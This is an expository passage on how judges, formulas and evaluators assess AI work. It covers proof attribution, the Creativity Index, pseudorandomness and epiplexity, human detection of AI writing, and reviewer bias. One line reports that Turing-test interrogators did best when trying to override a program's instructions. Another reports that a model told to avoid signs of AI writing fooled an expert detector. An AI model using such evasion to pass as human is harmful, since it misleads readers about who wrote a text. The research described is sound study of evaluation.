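Andreas Thom co-wrote one of the sources, the 2019 paper, but still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". So a judge with a good memory can tell where the parts of a proof came from, but also needs a standard for how much credit to give for combining them. Human mathematicians often build on one another's ideas, and their theorems count as new even when the lemmas are old.

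A similar question arose over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Scientific American confirms that OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem about them as the Clay Mathematics Institute had stated it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was emphatic that the key ideas belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. His claim about credit doesn't diminish what the system was able to do. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of its October release, OpenAI set out procedures for revising papers and citations and promised better citations in future.

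### A judge that searches the web

If experts miss sources because they can't remember everything, one remedy is to have a computer with a much larger memory look for them. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), Lu, Sclar and colleagues proposed the Creativity Index, a score that gets lower as more of a text can be rebuilt from passages already on the web.

To compute it, one chooses a length n and finds the share of words in the text that belong to no matching passage of n words or more. A passage matches if the archive contains it, either exactly or in nearly the same form. The index adds up these shares for every n from a chosen minimum upwards:

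Creativity Index = Σ uniq(x, n), for n ≥ L

Here x is the text, L is the minimum length, and uniq(x, n) is the share of unmatched words at length n.

Suppose the first six words of a 12-word sentence appear, in the same order, on a web page in the judge's archive, and nothing else in the sentence matches. For n = 5 and n = 6, half of the words are unmatched, so the share is 0.5. For n = 7 it is 1, because the six-word match is too short to count. Adding the three shares gives the sentence a score of 2. If the archive then gains a page containing words 7 to 11 of the sentence, only one word in 12 is unmatched for n = 5. That share drops to about 0.08, and the score of the unchanged sentence drops to about 1.58.

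Checking every possible passage would take far too long, because a 500-word text contains more than 123,000 runs of five or more words. Lu and colleagues use an algorithm called DJ Search, which marks the start and end of a passage. It moves the end marker forward as long as the archive contains the passage, and moves the start marker forward when it doesn't. This takes at most two look-ups per word, or 1,000 for the whole text.

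Lu and colleagues found that professional writers scored 66.2% higher on average than the language models of the time. They also found that alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and suit people's preferences, lowered the models' scores by 30.1% on average. These figures depend on what is in the archive, because any text it already contains scores zero. To score a famous novel fairly, one must first remove the novel and other people's quotations from it, or a judge with a perfect memory would treat the author's own words as copied.

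An unseen word sequence isn't necessarily creative. Words typed at random would get an almost perfect score for novelty, since nobody has written them in that order before. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues tested the connection by asking 26 expert writers to read human and AI passages closely and mark which expressions were creative. The writers considered whether each expression was original, made sense and suited its context. They were more likely to judge an expression creative if its word sequences were rarer, but they still judged about 91% of the rarest quarter not to be creative. In text from open-source models, though not in human writing, rarer wording also tended to fit its context less well.

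The index can also make the opposite mistake and give a high score to an old idea in new words. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that a model trained on scientific papers will reproduce their ideas and proofs, often rephrased, without saying where they came from. It calls this "automated plagiarism" because the fault lies in how the model generates text and requires no intention to deceive. "Plagiarism" may be too strong a word for a process without intent, but the borrowing is still hard for a judge to detect. Software that looks for copied text missed the 12 documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts identified. The experts had read far less than the software could search, but they recognised methods that were described differently. A judge therefore needs to compare ideas to detect this kind of borrowing, and a larger store of sentences is not enough on its own.

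### The Yang–Mills committee

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and it turned out to describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists had long used it successfully with approximations and simulations, but nobody had shown that an exact version satisfies a precise set of axioms. Proving this is the first step of another Millennium Prize problem.

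4gravitons had expected the problem to be partly social, because the field seemed to contain many competing sets of assumptions. One person might be convinced they had already solved it while another found the solution completely unsatisfactory. OpenAI took its proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, and Gross put together a committee to examine it. The committee included Arthur Jaffe, a major figure in the effort to make such theories mathematically consistent, and Michael Douglas, who had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov completed the group.

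A computer can check whether each step of a formal proof follows, but the committee also had to decide whether OpenAI had proved what it announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

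The committee also reviewed whether OpenAI had given fair credit, and was less satisfied on this point. In its statement of November 25, it wrote that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". It still accepted the proof. The two verdicts are compatible because a theorem can be correct and historically new while relying heavily on uncredited work. A proof-checking program would have accepted the same steps whoever had thought of them first, but the committee had to know the earlier work to see that credit was missing.

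Until then the committee had kept OpenAI's material private while it checked correctness and attribution, which annoyed many people. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that readers get a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But it decided that the physics community should settle such a policy through open discussion. On November 25 it released everything else OpenAI had sent, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about. Until the committee assesses these items, readers will have to work out for themselves which ideas are old.

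## Why can the same output look random to one observer and orderly to another?

A judge who had read every paper and remembered it all could still miss a pattern, because finding it might take too much computing. Ben mistook a repeating string of digits for noise because he could look back over only 100 of them, and a bigger notebook would have let him see the repetition. But short programs can print other strings that, as far as anyone knows, look like noise to observers with ordinary computers, however good their memory is.

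### The shortest program

Suppose someone flips a fair coin a million times and writes 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The string 010101… is exactly as probable as any particular jumble, so an observer who expects a fair coin has the same prediction loss on both. Still, one of them has an obvious pattern. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others found a way to express the difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

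K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a computer chosen in advance, p is a program that makes it print x and then stop, and |p| is the program's length in bits. A program for the alternating string can be as short as "print 01 half a million times". For most jumbled strings, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Choosing a different computer changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits.

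The definition of Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length but not its running time. A program that finishes in a second and one that takes billions of years count the same if they have the same length. The measure therefore describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could find.

Even that observer would need more than an ordinary computer, since no program can work out K(x) for every x. Finding a short program for a string shows that the string is simple, but showing that a string is complex is much harder. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it can't prove that any particular string is that complex, even though almost all long strings are.

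### A million bits from 128

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that looks random. One way to build a generator is to use the seed as the key of a cipher and encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each encrypted number is 128 bits long, 7,813 of them are enough for a million bits.

Anyone who holds a 128-bit seed can run the same program and predict all million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is small, because the program and the seed together might take a few thousand bits. An observer who knows the program but not the seed could in principle try every seed. After a few hundred bits of output, only one seed would still fit, and the observer could predict the rest. But there are 2¹²⁸ seeds, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each trying a billion seeds a second, would need about 11 trillion years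 to try them all.

To define "looks random", cryptographers imagine a test D that receives a string and outputs 1 if it judges that the string came from the generator G. The generator is pseudorandom against a class of observers if, for every test D that they could run,

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | < ε

Here s is a random seed, u is a truly random string as long as the output, and ε is a very small number. In words, the test must output 1 almost equally often for both kinds of string. For example, a test might output 1 whenever more than 501,000 of the million bits are ones. This happens for about 2.3% of truly random strings. If it happened for 10% of a generator's outputs, the difference would be 0.077, and the generator would fail. A test that tried every seed would output 1 for everything the generator produces and for almost no truly random strings, so its difference would be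 close to 1. The definition permits this because no efficient observer can run that test.

In the usual version, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, and ε must shrink faster than one over any such power. These conditions describe what happens as seeds get longer, so for a seed of exactly 128 bits one has to state a time limit and a value of ε instead. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that the definition is equivalent to one about prediction, in which no efficient observer who has seen part of the output can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The observer without the seed therefore has a total prediction loss of about a million bits on an output that the seed's owner predicts with no loss.

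Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, and the mental calculator reversed a small case of it when she factored 9,991 into 97 times 103. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) described the possibility of truly secure cryptography as still an open question.

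What looks random can also change when observers improve. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". These discoveries show that a pattern can escape expert observers for years before stronger ones find it, but they don't mean that the generator described above is unsafe.

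### Separating noise from structure

Kolmogorov complexity rates the million bits as simple, which is little use to an observer who can't find the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures that include a time limit. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within T steps. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

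|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length, and the second is its expected prediction loss in bits. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. Its expected loss is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that still looks random to that observer.

Take 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats the coin as fair needs 10,000 bits to encode the flips, while one that knows the bias needs only about 4,690. If the second program is itself 100 bits long, the total is about 4,790 bits. The epiplexity, which measures structure, is then about 100 bits, and the time-bounded entropy, which measures noise, is about 4,690. More flips would add noise but hardly any structure.

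Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy almost equal to its length, while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant. In the example, an efficient observer sees nearly a million bits of noise, although only the 128-bit seed was random. John von Neumann said in 1951 that anyone who produces random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". He was right about observers with unlimited time, but for observers with limited time, a fixed calculation can turn a little randomness into a lot.

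Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate both quantities from the training curve, which shows how the loss falls as a network sees more data. Epiplexity is roughly the area between the curve and the final loss. Time-bounded entropy is the final loss per token (a small unit of data) multiplied by the number of tokens to predict.

Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 1 bit per token over the first million tokens and then stays there. The estimated structure is the area between the curve and its final level, which is one million bits. For a dataset of ten million tokens, the noise is 1 bit per token, or ten million bits in total. The area is small both for pure noise, where the curve is flat, and for a simple pattern, where the curve drops almost at once.

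This area estimate rests partly on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method, typically 2 to 10 times slower, trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step. The area estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

### Three rules and 48 steps

Finzi and colleagues tested the measures on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values can be combined in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The team trained language-model networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, and estimated the measures for 100 million tokens of output.

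Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out and the row has moved 48 places, so the networks soon predicted it almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, their loss never fell, which means maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture, in which the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the team used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

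All three rules are equally easy to follow one step at a time. Working out the final row takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in a table with eight entries, which a person could do by hand in an afternoon. Rule 30 looked random to the networks, but they had at most nine layers and had to predict the final row without writing out the rows in between. The experiment is good evidence that "random" depends on the observer, but it doesn't show that every efficient observer would fail to predict 48 steps of rule 30.

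The order in which an observer receives the data can also affect how much structure it finds. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. A network that sees the moves first can work out the position by applying them in order, while one that sees the position first has to work out how the players might have reached it. With enough computing, networks trained in this harder order were left with more unexplained noise but also learned more structure. After further training, they were better at judging who was winning, though no better at chess puzzles.

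Data can also contain a lot of information but very little structure. Using the same computing budget for each type of data, the team estimated that ordinary text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

A network that has learned more structure may do better on tasks it wasn't trained for. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) say the original work left this idea largely untested. They trained a small network on each of five kinds of text and found that higher epiplexity went with better average scores on seven other tasks (a correlation of 0.88). With only five data points, this is suggestive at best. Epiplexity also doesn't take into account what the structure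 is about, so a network could learn a lot that doesn't help with the task at hand.

### Learning more than the rules

Conway's Game of Life suggests that an observer with more computing time does not always find more structure. The game uses a grid of cells that are alive or dead, each with eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce blocks that never change, blinkers that alternate between two shapes, and gliders that travel diagonally.

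An observer with unlimited time can predict any future board just by running the rules. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, 1,000 steps take a billion cell updates. An observer without time for that has to find shortcuts. For example, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it will move 250 cells in 1,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. To predict what happens when it hits a block, the observer has to learn about collisions too. This catalogue of objects, speeds and collisions is far longer than the rules, and a bigger board has room for more kinds of object. The observer with less time therefore learns more structure, although the one who runs the rules still makes better predictions.

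Finzi and colleagues argue for this but haven't proved it for the Game of Life. Their evidence comes from rule 54, which also produces moving patterns that collide. They trained some networks to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly and others to write out an intermediate row every four steps. At low compute budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself and had enough compute to apply it.

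Chess is similar. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play if it had time to examine every line. AlphaZero, which didn't have that time, uses networks with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon in natural data, where more computing usually reveals more structure.

Telling an observer the rules behind an output doesn't always help. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the structure left to learn in a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. This works only if the learner has time to run the code. A Game of Life player who knows both rules but lacks the time to run them still needs to know about gliders to predict what the board will do.

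An observer may also have to learn more than it took to produce the data. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a version of this with rule 30, running a row of 32 cells for only four steps and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the network. With five hidden, there were 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows, and the loss settled at 5 bits, the best possible. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network were trying every possible starting row and discarding those that didn't fit, while the program that made the data had to run only one.

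### From pseudorandom to pseudointelligent

Murty and colleagues apply the definition of pseudorandomness to capability. They replace the truly random string with a real capability μ, the fixed pattern of acceptable answers, and the generator with a model g. An evaluator e asks a series of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects whatever is answering. The evaluator can't tell the model from the real capability if

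| Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ] | ≤ ε

A model counts as having a capability, relative to a stated class of evaluators, if no evaluator in that class can tell the model from the real thing. Murty and colleagues think of intelligence as the ability to learn, so their full definition is about the method that trains the model. The method and the evaluator each learn from separate samples of the capability. For every capability on a stated list, the evaluator must, with high probability, fail to tell the trained model from the real thing.

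Suppose a model answers one arithmetic question in 1,000 wrong, at random. An evaluator asks 100 random questions and rejects the model if any answer is wrong. It would never reject a system that always answers correctly, and it rejects the model about 9.5% of the time. If ε, the largest difference allowed between those two rates, is 0.1, the model passes. An evaluator that asks 3,000 questions rejects the model about 95% of the time, so the model fails that evaluator's test. If the model instead got every sum of one kind wrong and all others right, an evaluator that knew which kind would need only one question.

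The claim "this model can do arithmetic" is incomplete without the evaluator the model passed. Murty and colleagues want people making such claims to report how many examples the evaluator learned from and how much computing it used, and they argue that evaluators need more resources as models get more. They also reject claims that rest on an evaluator derived from the trained model. For example, a model that has learned that 7 times 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct when it grades its own work.

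*Video-Index* (2026), a set of tests for video understanding, applies a similar idea by naming classes of test-takers. The weakest class receives only the multiple-choice options, and stronger classes receive more of the input. If a program without the video scores almost as well as one with it, a high score is weak evidence of video understanding.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The pseudorandom string, for example, comes from a 128-bit seed whether or not anyone can tell. Murty and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe their subject as perceived intelligence, and say that passing Turing's test shows only that a particular evaluator can't distinguish the machine from a human, not that the machine has human-level learning or comprehension.

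In cryptography, the undetected difference does little harm. Suppose a sorting program that makes random choices ran noticeably slower with generated bits than with real coin flips. Timing the program would then be an efficient way to tell the two apart, but by definition no efficient observer can do that. Generated bits are therefore good enough for any efficient use whose results an observer can measure efficiently.

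A class of evaluators for an AI model is much narrower, and users will ask questions that no evaluator in it would ask. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use may not match the class. Even when users ask the same kinds of questions, they ask far more of them. The model that is wrong once in 1,000 questions passes the 100-question evaluator, but if users ask it a million questions a day, it will give about 1,000 wrong answers.

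## Do judges with different knowledge reach different verdicts on the same work?

An evaluator's verdict depends on what they already know as well as how many questions they can ask. Researchers have tested the effect of knowledge by giving the same poems, articles or research proposals to people with different training. Their verdicts often differ, and they might do so for two distinct reasons.

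When experts and beginners disagree about a work, the experts may have noticed more, or they may have different tastes. Suppose the last line of a sonnet doesn't rhyme. A casual reader doesn't notice, a poet admires it, and a critic thinks it spoils the poem. The casual reader has noticed less than the other two, and might reconsider if someone pointed out the missing rhyme. The poet and the critic both noticed it but differ in taste, much as the mental calculator's spectators had different standards for a genius.

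### Telling machine writing from human writing

Experiments in which judges decide whether a machine wrote a text are a good way to measure perception, because there is a right answer. A judge who keeps getting it right must be noticing something relevant, whatever their taste.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five written by ChatGPT in that poet's style. The readers correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or by AI 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. With 16,340 judgements, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the shortfall. The readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

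Porter and Machery think that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one participant wrote of T. S. Eliot's lines, "IT DIDNT MAKE SENSE TO ME". In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems more highly than the human poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor suggests that this might be a matter of taste. Explaining the poems to the readers could have tested the two ideas. If someone dislikes Eliot because they can't follow him, an explanation might change their rating, but it probably won't if they prefer plain verse.

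The second experiment also showed that a verdict can depend on something outside the poem. According to Springer Nature's press release, *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, people rated a poem lower when its label led them to believe that a machine had written it, even if a person had.

The main weakness of both experiments is the lack of an expert group. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, points out how little the readers knew about poetry. Readers with more experience did no better, but that is weak evidence of what a poet or a critic would have noticed.

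In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, play a version of Turing's imitation game. Each interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who uses internet slang, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

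Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy, but the students did better than the Prolific group against every version of every program. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions, for example, the students mistook the program for the human in 45% of games, while the Prolific group did so in 65%. The two groups differed in the humans they talked to as well as in what they knew, and the students may have found it easier to recognise a fellow student than the Prolific participants did to recognise a stranger.

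The experiment's main weakness for comparing judges is that each interrogator helped create the conversation they judged, so those who asked better questions got better evidence. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the program's instructions, but in 61% of games they made small talk.

### Editors who spot AI articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read the same 60 articles, half from publications such as the *New York Times* and half by GPT-4o. Four of the readers didn't use chatbots for writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also thought about 52% of the human articles were by AI, so they could hardly tell the difference. The other five often used chatbots for writing, and most worked as editors, writers or proofreaders. They recognised 93%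 of the AI articles and mistook only about 3% of the human ones for AI. These five then read 240 more articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had disguised. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong about only one.

The experts knew which words and phrases AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts suspected any fancy word and took a neutral tone as a sign of AI. Like the readers of poems, they noticed real features of the text but didn't know what those features meant. A judge's confidence is a poor guide to how much they have seen. The non-experts' average confidence was 4.03 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.39 for the experts. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* notes that people have also been very sure of near-chance judgements about AI faces, videos and artworks.

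The study's main weakness is how Russell and colleagues chose the experts. One expert was the only successful reader in a pilot test. To find more, the team recruited ten people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group. Five people got at least four right, and four of those five then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. Nobody could realistically do that by guessing, and the later 240 articles played no part in the selection, so the skill is real. But only four of the ten recruits qualified, so the study doesn't show that frequent users in general have this skill.

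These results are compatible with Jones and Bergen's finding that frequent chatbot use didn't help. Someone can chat with a program every day without studying its prose as an editor would. One of the four non-experts used chatbots daily, but not for writing.

The skill can also be quite narrow. One of the five experts recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those from a newer model, o1-pro. After the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the expert recognised none. This expert had taken contractions and slang to be signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The best models are now much stronger than any in these experiments, so the success rates may not hold today.

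Judges may do even worse if a text could be a mixture of human and AI writing. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* included this as a possible answer, and its human raters correctly identified only five of 30 human texts and three of 30 that AI had written from scratch.

### Trained writers and general readers

There is no agreed right answer to whether a text is well written, so it is harder to explain why judges disagree about it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with 516 general readers with college degrees. Participants saw pairs of passages of up to 450 words, one by a person and one by AI, both in the style of the same well-known author. Without knowing which was which, they chose either the better-written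 passage or the one closer in style to an original passage by that author.

Some of the AI passages came from ordinary chatbots, which received the same instructions and 20 sample excerpts as the human writers. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing AI. On style, the trained writers' odds ratio for the fine-tuned passages was 8.16. The square root of 8.16 is about 2.9, so they chose the AI passage about 2.9 times as often as the human one (not eight times), or 74% of the time. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives the following shares of choices that went to AI.

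| Readers and question | Ordinary chatbot | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

General readers and trained writers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of ordinary chatbots' writing. Both groups preferred AI writing when it came from the fine-tuned models, general readers by a wider margin. The trained writers couldn't have been objecting to machine writing as such, since they chose it more often than not once its style had changed.

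The trained writers probably objected to the chatbots' habits, such as clichés and overwrought metaphors. An automatic detector identified 97% of the ordinary chatbots' passages as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the ordinary passages, the more machine-like the detector rated a passage, the less the trained writers liked it. This pattern was much weaker among general readers. In explaining their choices, the trained writers sometimes independently picked out the same phrase, such as a metaphor about uncooked spaghetti that two of them objected to.

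This suggests that the trained writers saw more, but it doesn't rule out a difference in taste. General readers may have missed the clichés, or noticed them and not minded. The style question is better evidence of a difference in perception, because everyone had the original passage for comparison. General readers found the chatbots' imitations about as close to the original as the human ones, while the trained writers saw a clear difference.

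The general readers also hardly agreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement on the quality of the ordinary chatbots' passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Low agreement could come from varied tastes or careless reading, although the team excluded people who rushed. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a larger test with a similar average, a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

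The experiment's main weakness is that the AI competed with talented imitators on short passages, not with the famous authors themselves. The imitators were the 28 trained writers, who also judged the passages, though nobody judged their own. The fine-tuned results also rest on only 30 AI passages, one for each of 30 authors.

### Specialists judging their own field

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether scientists judged a grant proposal differently depending on how well they knew its topic. At an American medical school, 142 accomplished researchers each scored about 15 of 150 proposals on hormone-related disease, rating their likely impact from 1 to 10. This gave 2,130 scores. The team assigned the proposals at random and hid everyone's names.

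The team measured how far a proposal was from an evaluator's own work by comparing its keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest proposals scored about 0.9 points lower than the farthest, after the team adjusted for differences between proposals and for some evaluators being harsher than others. This gap is about half the standard deviation of the adjusted scores.

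Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. If outsiders were simply less certain, their scores should have varied more, but they didn't. If evaluators were marking down their rivals, one might expect an especially sharp drop for the closest proposals, but the scores fell steadily. Boudreau and colleagues favour the third explanation, that specialists see more in a proposal and that much of what only they see counts against it. For example, a non-specialist can see why a cure would be valuable but may not see why the experiment might fail.

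The study's main weakness is that its evidence for this explanation is indirect. Nobody recorded which faults each evaluator noticed, and nobody knows how good the proposals were. The experiment therefore can't rule out that specialists noticed the same faults as outsiders but held their own field to a higher standard.

Knowing who the applicants are may also affect a judge's verdict. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together.

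### One system and many specialists

Specialists are harsher on work in their own field, which is a problem when one AI system works in every field and each judge knows only one or two. Suppose a model writes one proposal in each of ten fields, all equally good, and ten specialists, one from each field, score all ten. Each gives 5 to the proposal in their own field and 6 to the others. Each specialist will then think the model is weaker in their own field than in the other nine.

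The average of all the scores is 5.9, but specialists judging their own fields give an average of 5. Most of the scores come from outsiders, so adding another ten judges with the same mix of backgrounds won't close the gap. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that averaging can make up for what outsiders can't see. When they ranked each proposal by the score of the evaluator closest to its field instead of the group's average, proposals moved an average of about 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement is noise from relying on one person's score.

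The gap between 5 and 5.9 could mean that the specialists found real faults or that they are too strict. One could check by also giving them proposals by human researchers in their own fields, without saying who wrote which. If they mark these down just as much, their low scores are only weak evidence about the model in particular.

Work that combines two fields is harder to judge, because a specialist may understand only half of it. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower than similar but less novel ones. A system that knows every field could produce many new combinations, so its work might be marked down more than a human specialist's. But the link between novelty and low scores was weak before the team adjusted for other features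 of the proposals, and the most novel proposals may really have been less promising.

All the evaluators in this experiment were medical researchers, so the effect could differ when a chemist judges history. AI models could serve as judges with knowledge of both fields, though they have their own weaknesses.

### Recognising better work

Seeing better work doesn't always help people recognise it. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with others. The lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, but they put themselves at about the 62nd.

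A few weeks after the grammar test, the psychologists invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters and gave each of them five other people's tests to mark. These ranged from poor to very good, so the weak students saw some work better than their own. They marked the tests less accurately than the strong students did, and they didn't lower their opinion of themselves.

The strong students at first underestimated their standing, then raised their estimates after marking the tests. According to *Is the Dunning-Kruger Effect real?* (Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), Kruger and Dunning attributed such underestimates to the "false-consensus effect", here the assumption that other people had done about as well. The strong students could correct this mistake because they could see that the other tests were worse. The experiment's main weakness is that it compared only a few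 dozen students on one kind of test.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* raises a statistical objection to the best-known part of this research, the gap between scores and self-ratings. Suppose 100 people take a test and each then guesses their percentile by drawing a number from 1 to 100 out of a hat. The bottom quarter are at about the 13th percentile but guess about 50 on average, so they seem to overrate themselves by 37 points. The top quarter are at about the 88th and also guess about 50, so they seem to underrate themselves. This pattern appears even though the guesses are unrelated to skill, because the test score both determines each person's group and is subtracted from their guess.

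The people in this example don't know how good they are, so weak performers overrate themselves. Strong performers know just as little about their own ability, so the pattern can't show that a lack of skill makes people worse at judging themselves, which is what Kruger and Dunning wanted to explain.

In reply, researchers studied chess players, who have official ratings and know what they mean. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers also registered in advance how they would collect and analyse the data. They still found overconfidence, including among weak players. This is stronger evidence than self-ratings for humour, which is hard to measure objectively. But it concerns players' opinions of themselves, not how well they judge other people's games. The marking experiment is more relevant to judging others. It is also less vulnerable to the statistical objection, because it compared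 the same students' self-ratings before and after they saw other people's work.

Kruger and Dunning's logic study is the clearest test of whether people misjudge work because they can't see its mistakes. Students took a logic test, and about half of them then had a short lesson on solving that type of problem. All the students then reviewed their original answers. Those who had taken the lesson rated their own performance much more accurately, and the improvement was greatest among those who had done badly. The answers and the standard for a correct one hadn't changed, so the lesson must have helped the students see mistakes they had missed.

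The same method could help with disagreements about poems and prose. Researchers could show general readers the clichés that trained writers had marked, then ask again which passage was better. Readers who still preferred the passage with the clichés would probably have different taste from the trained writers. A change of mind would be harder to interpret, because readers might only be deferring to the trained writers. This is less of a problem in logic, where students can check for themselves whether each step follows.

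## Is there a measure of intelligence that needs no observer?

If judges overlook mistakes and have different tastes, one remedy is to replace them with a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the most ambitious such formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ couldn't provide one, because an IQ score only compares a person with other people, and the average for machines would shift as technology advanced. They drew on experts' definitions to define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed this definition as an equation.

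### A score across every computable environment

An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. The environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that learns from earlier rounds will change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

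The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

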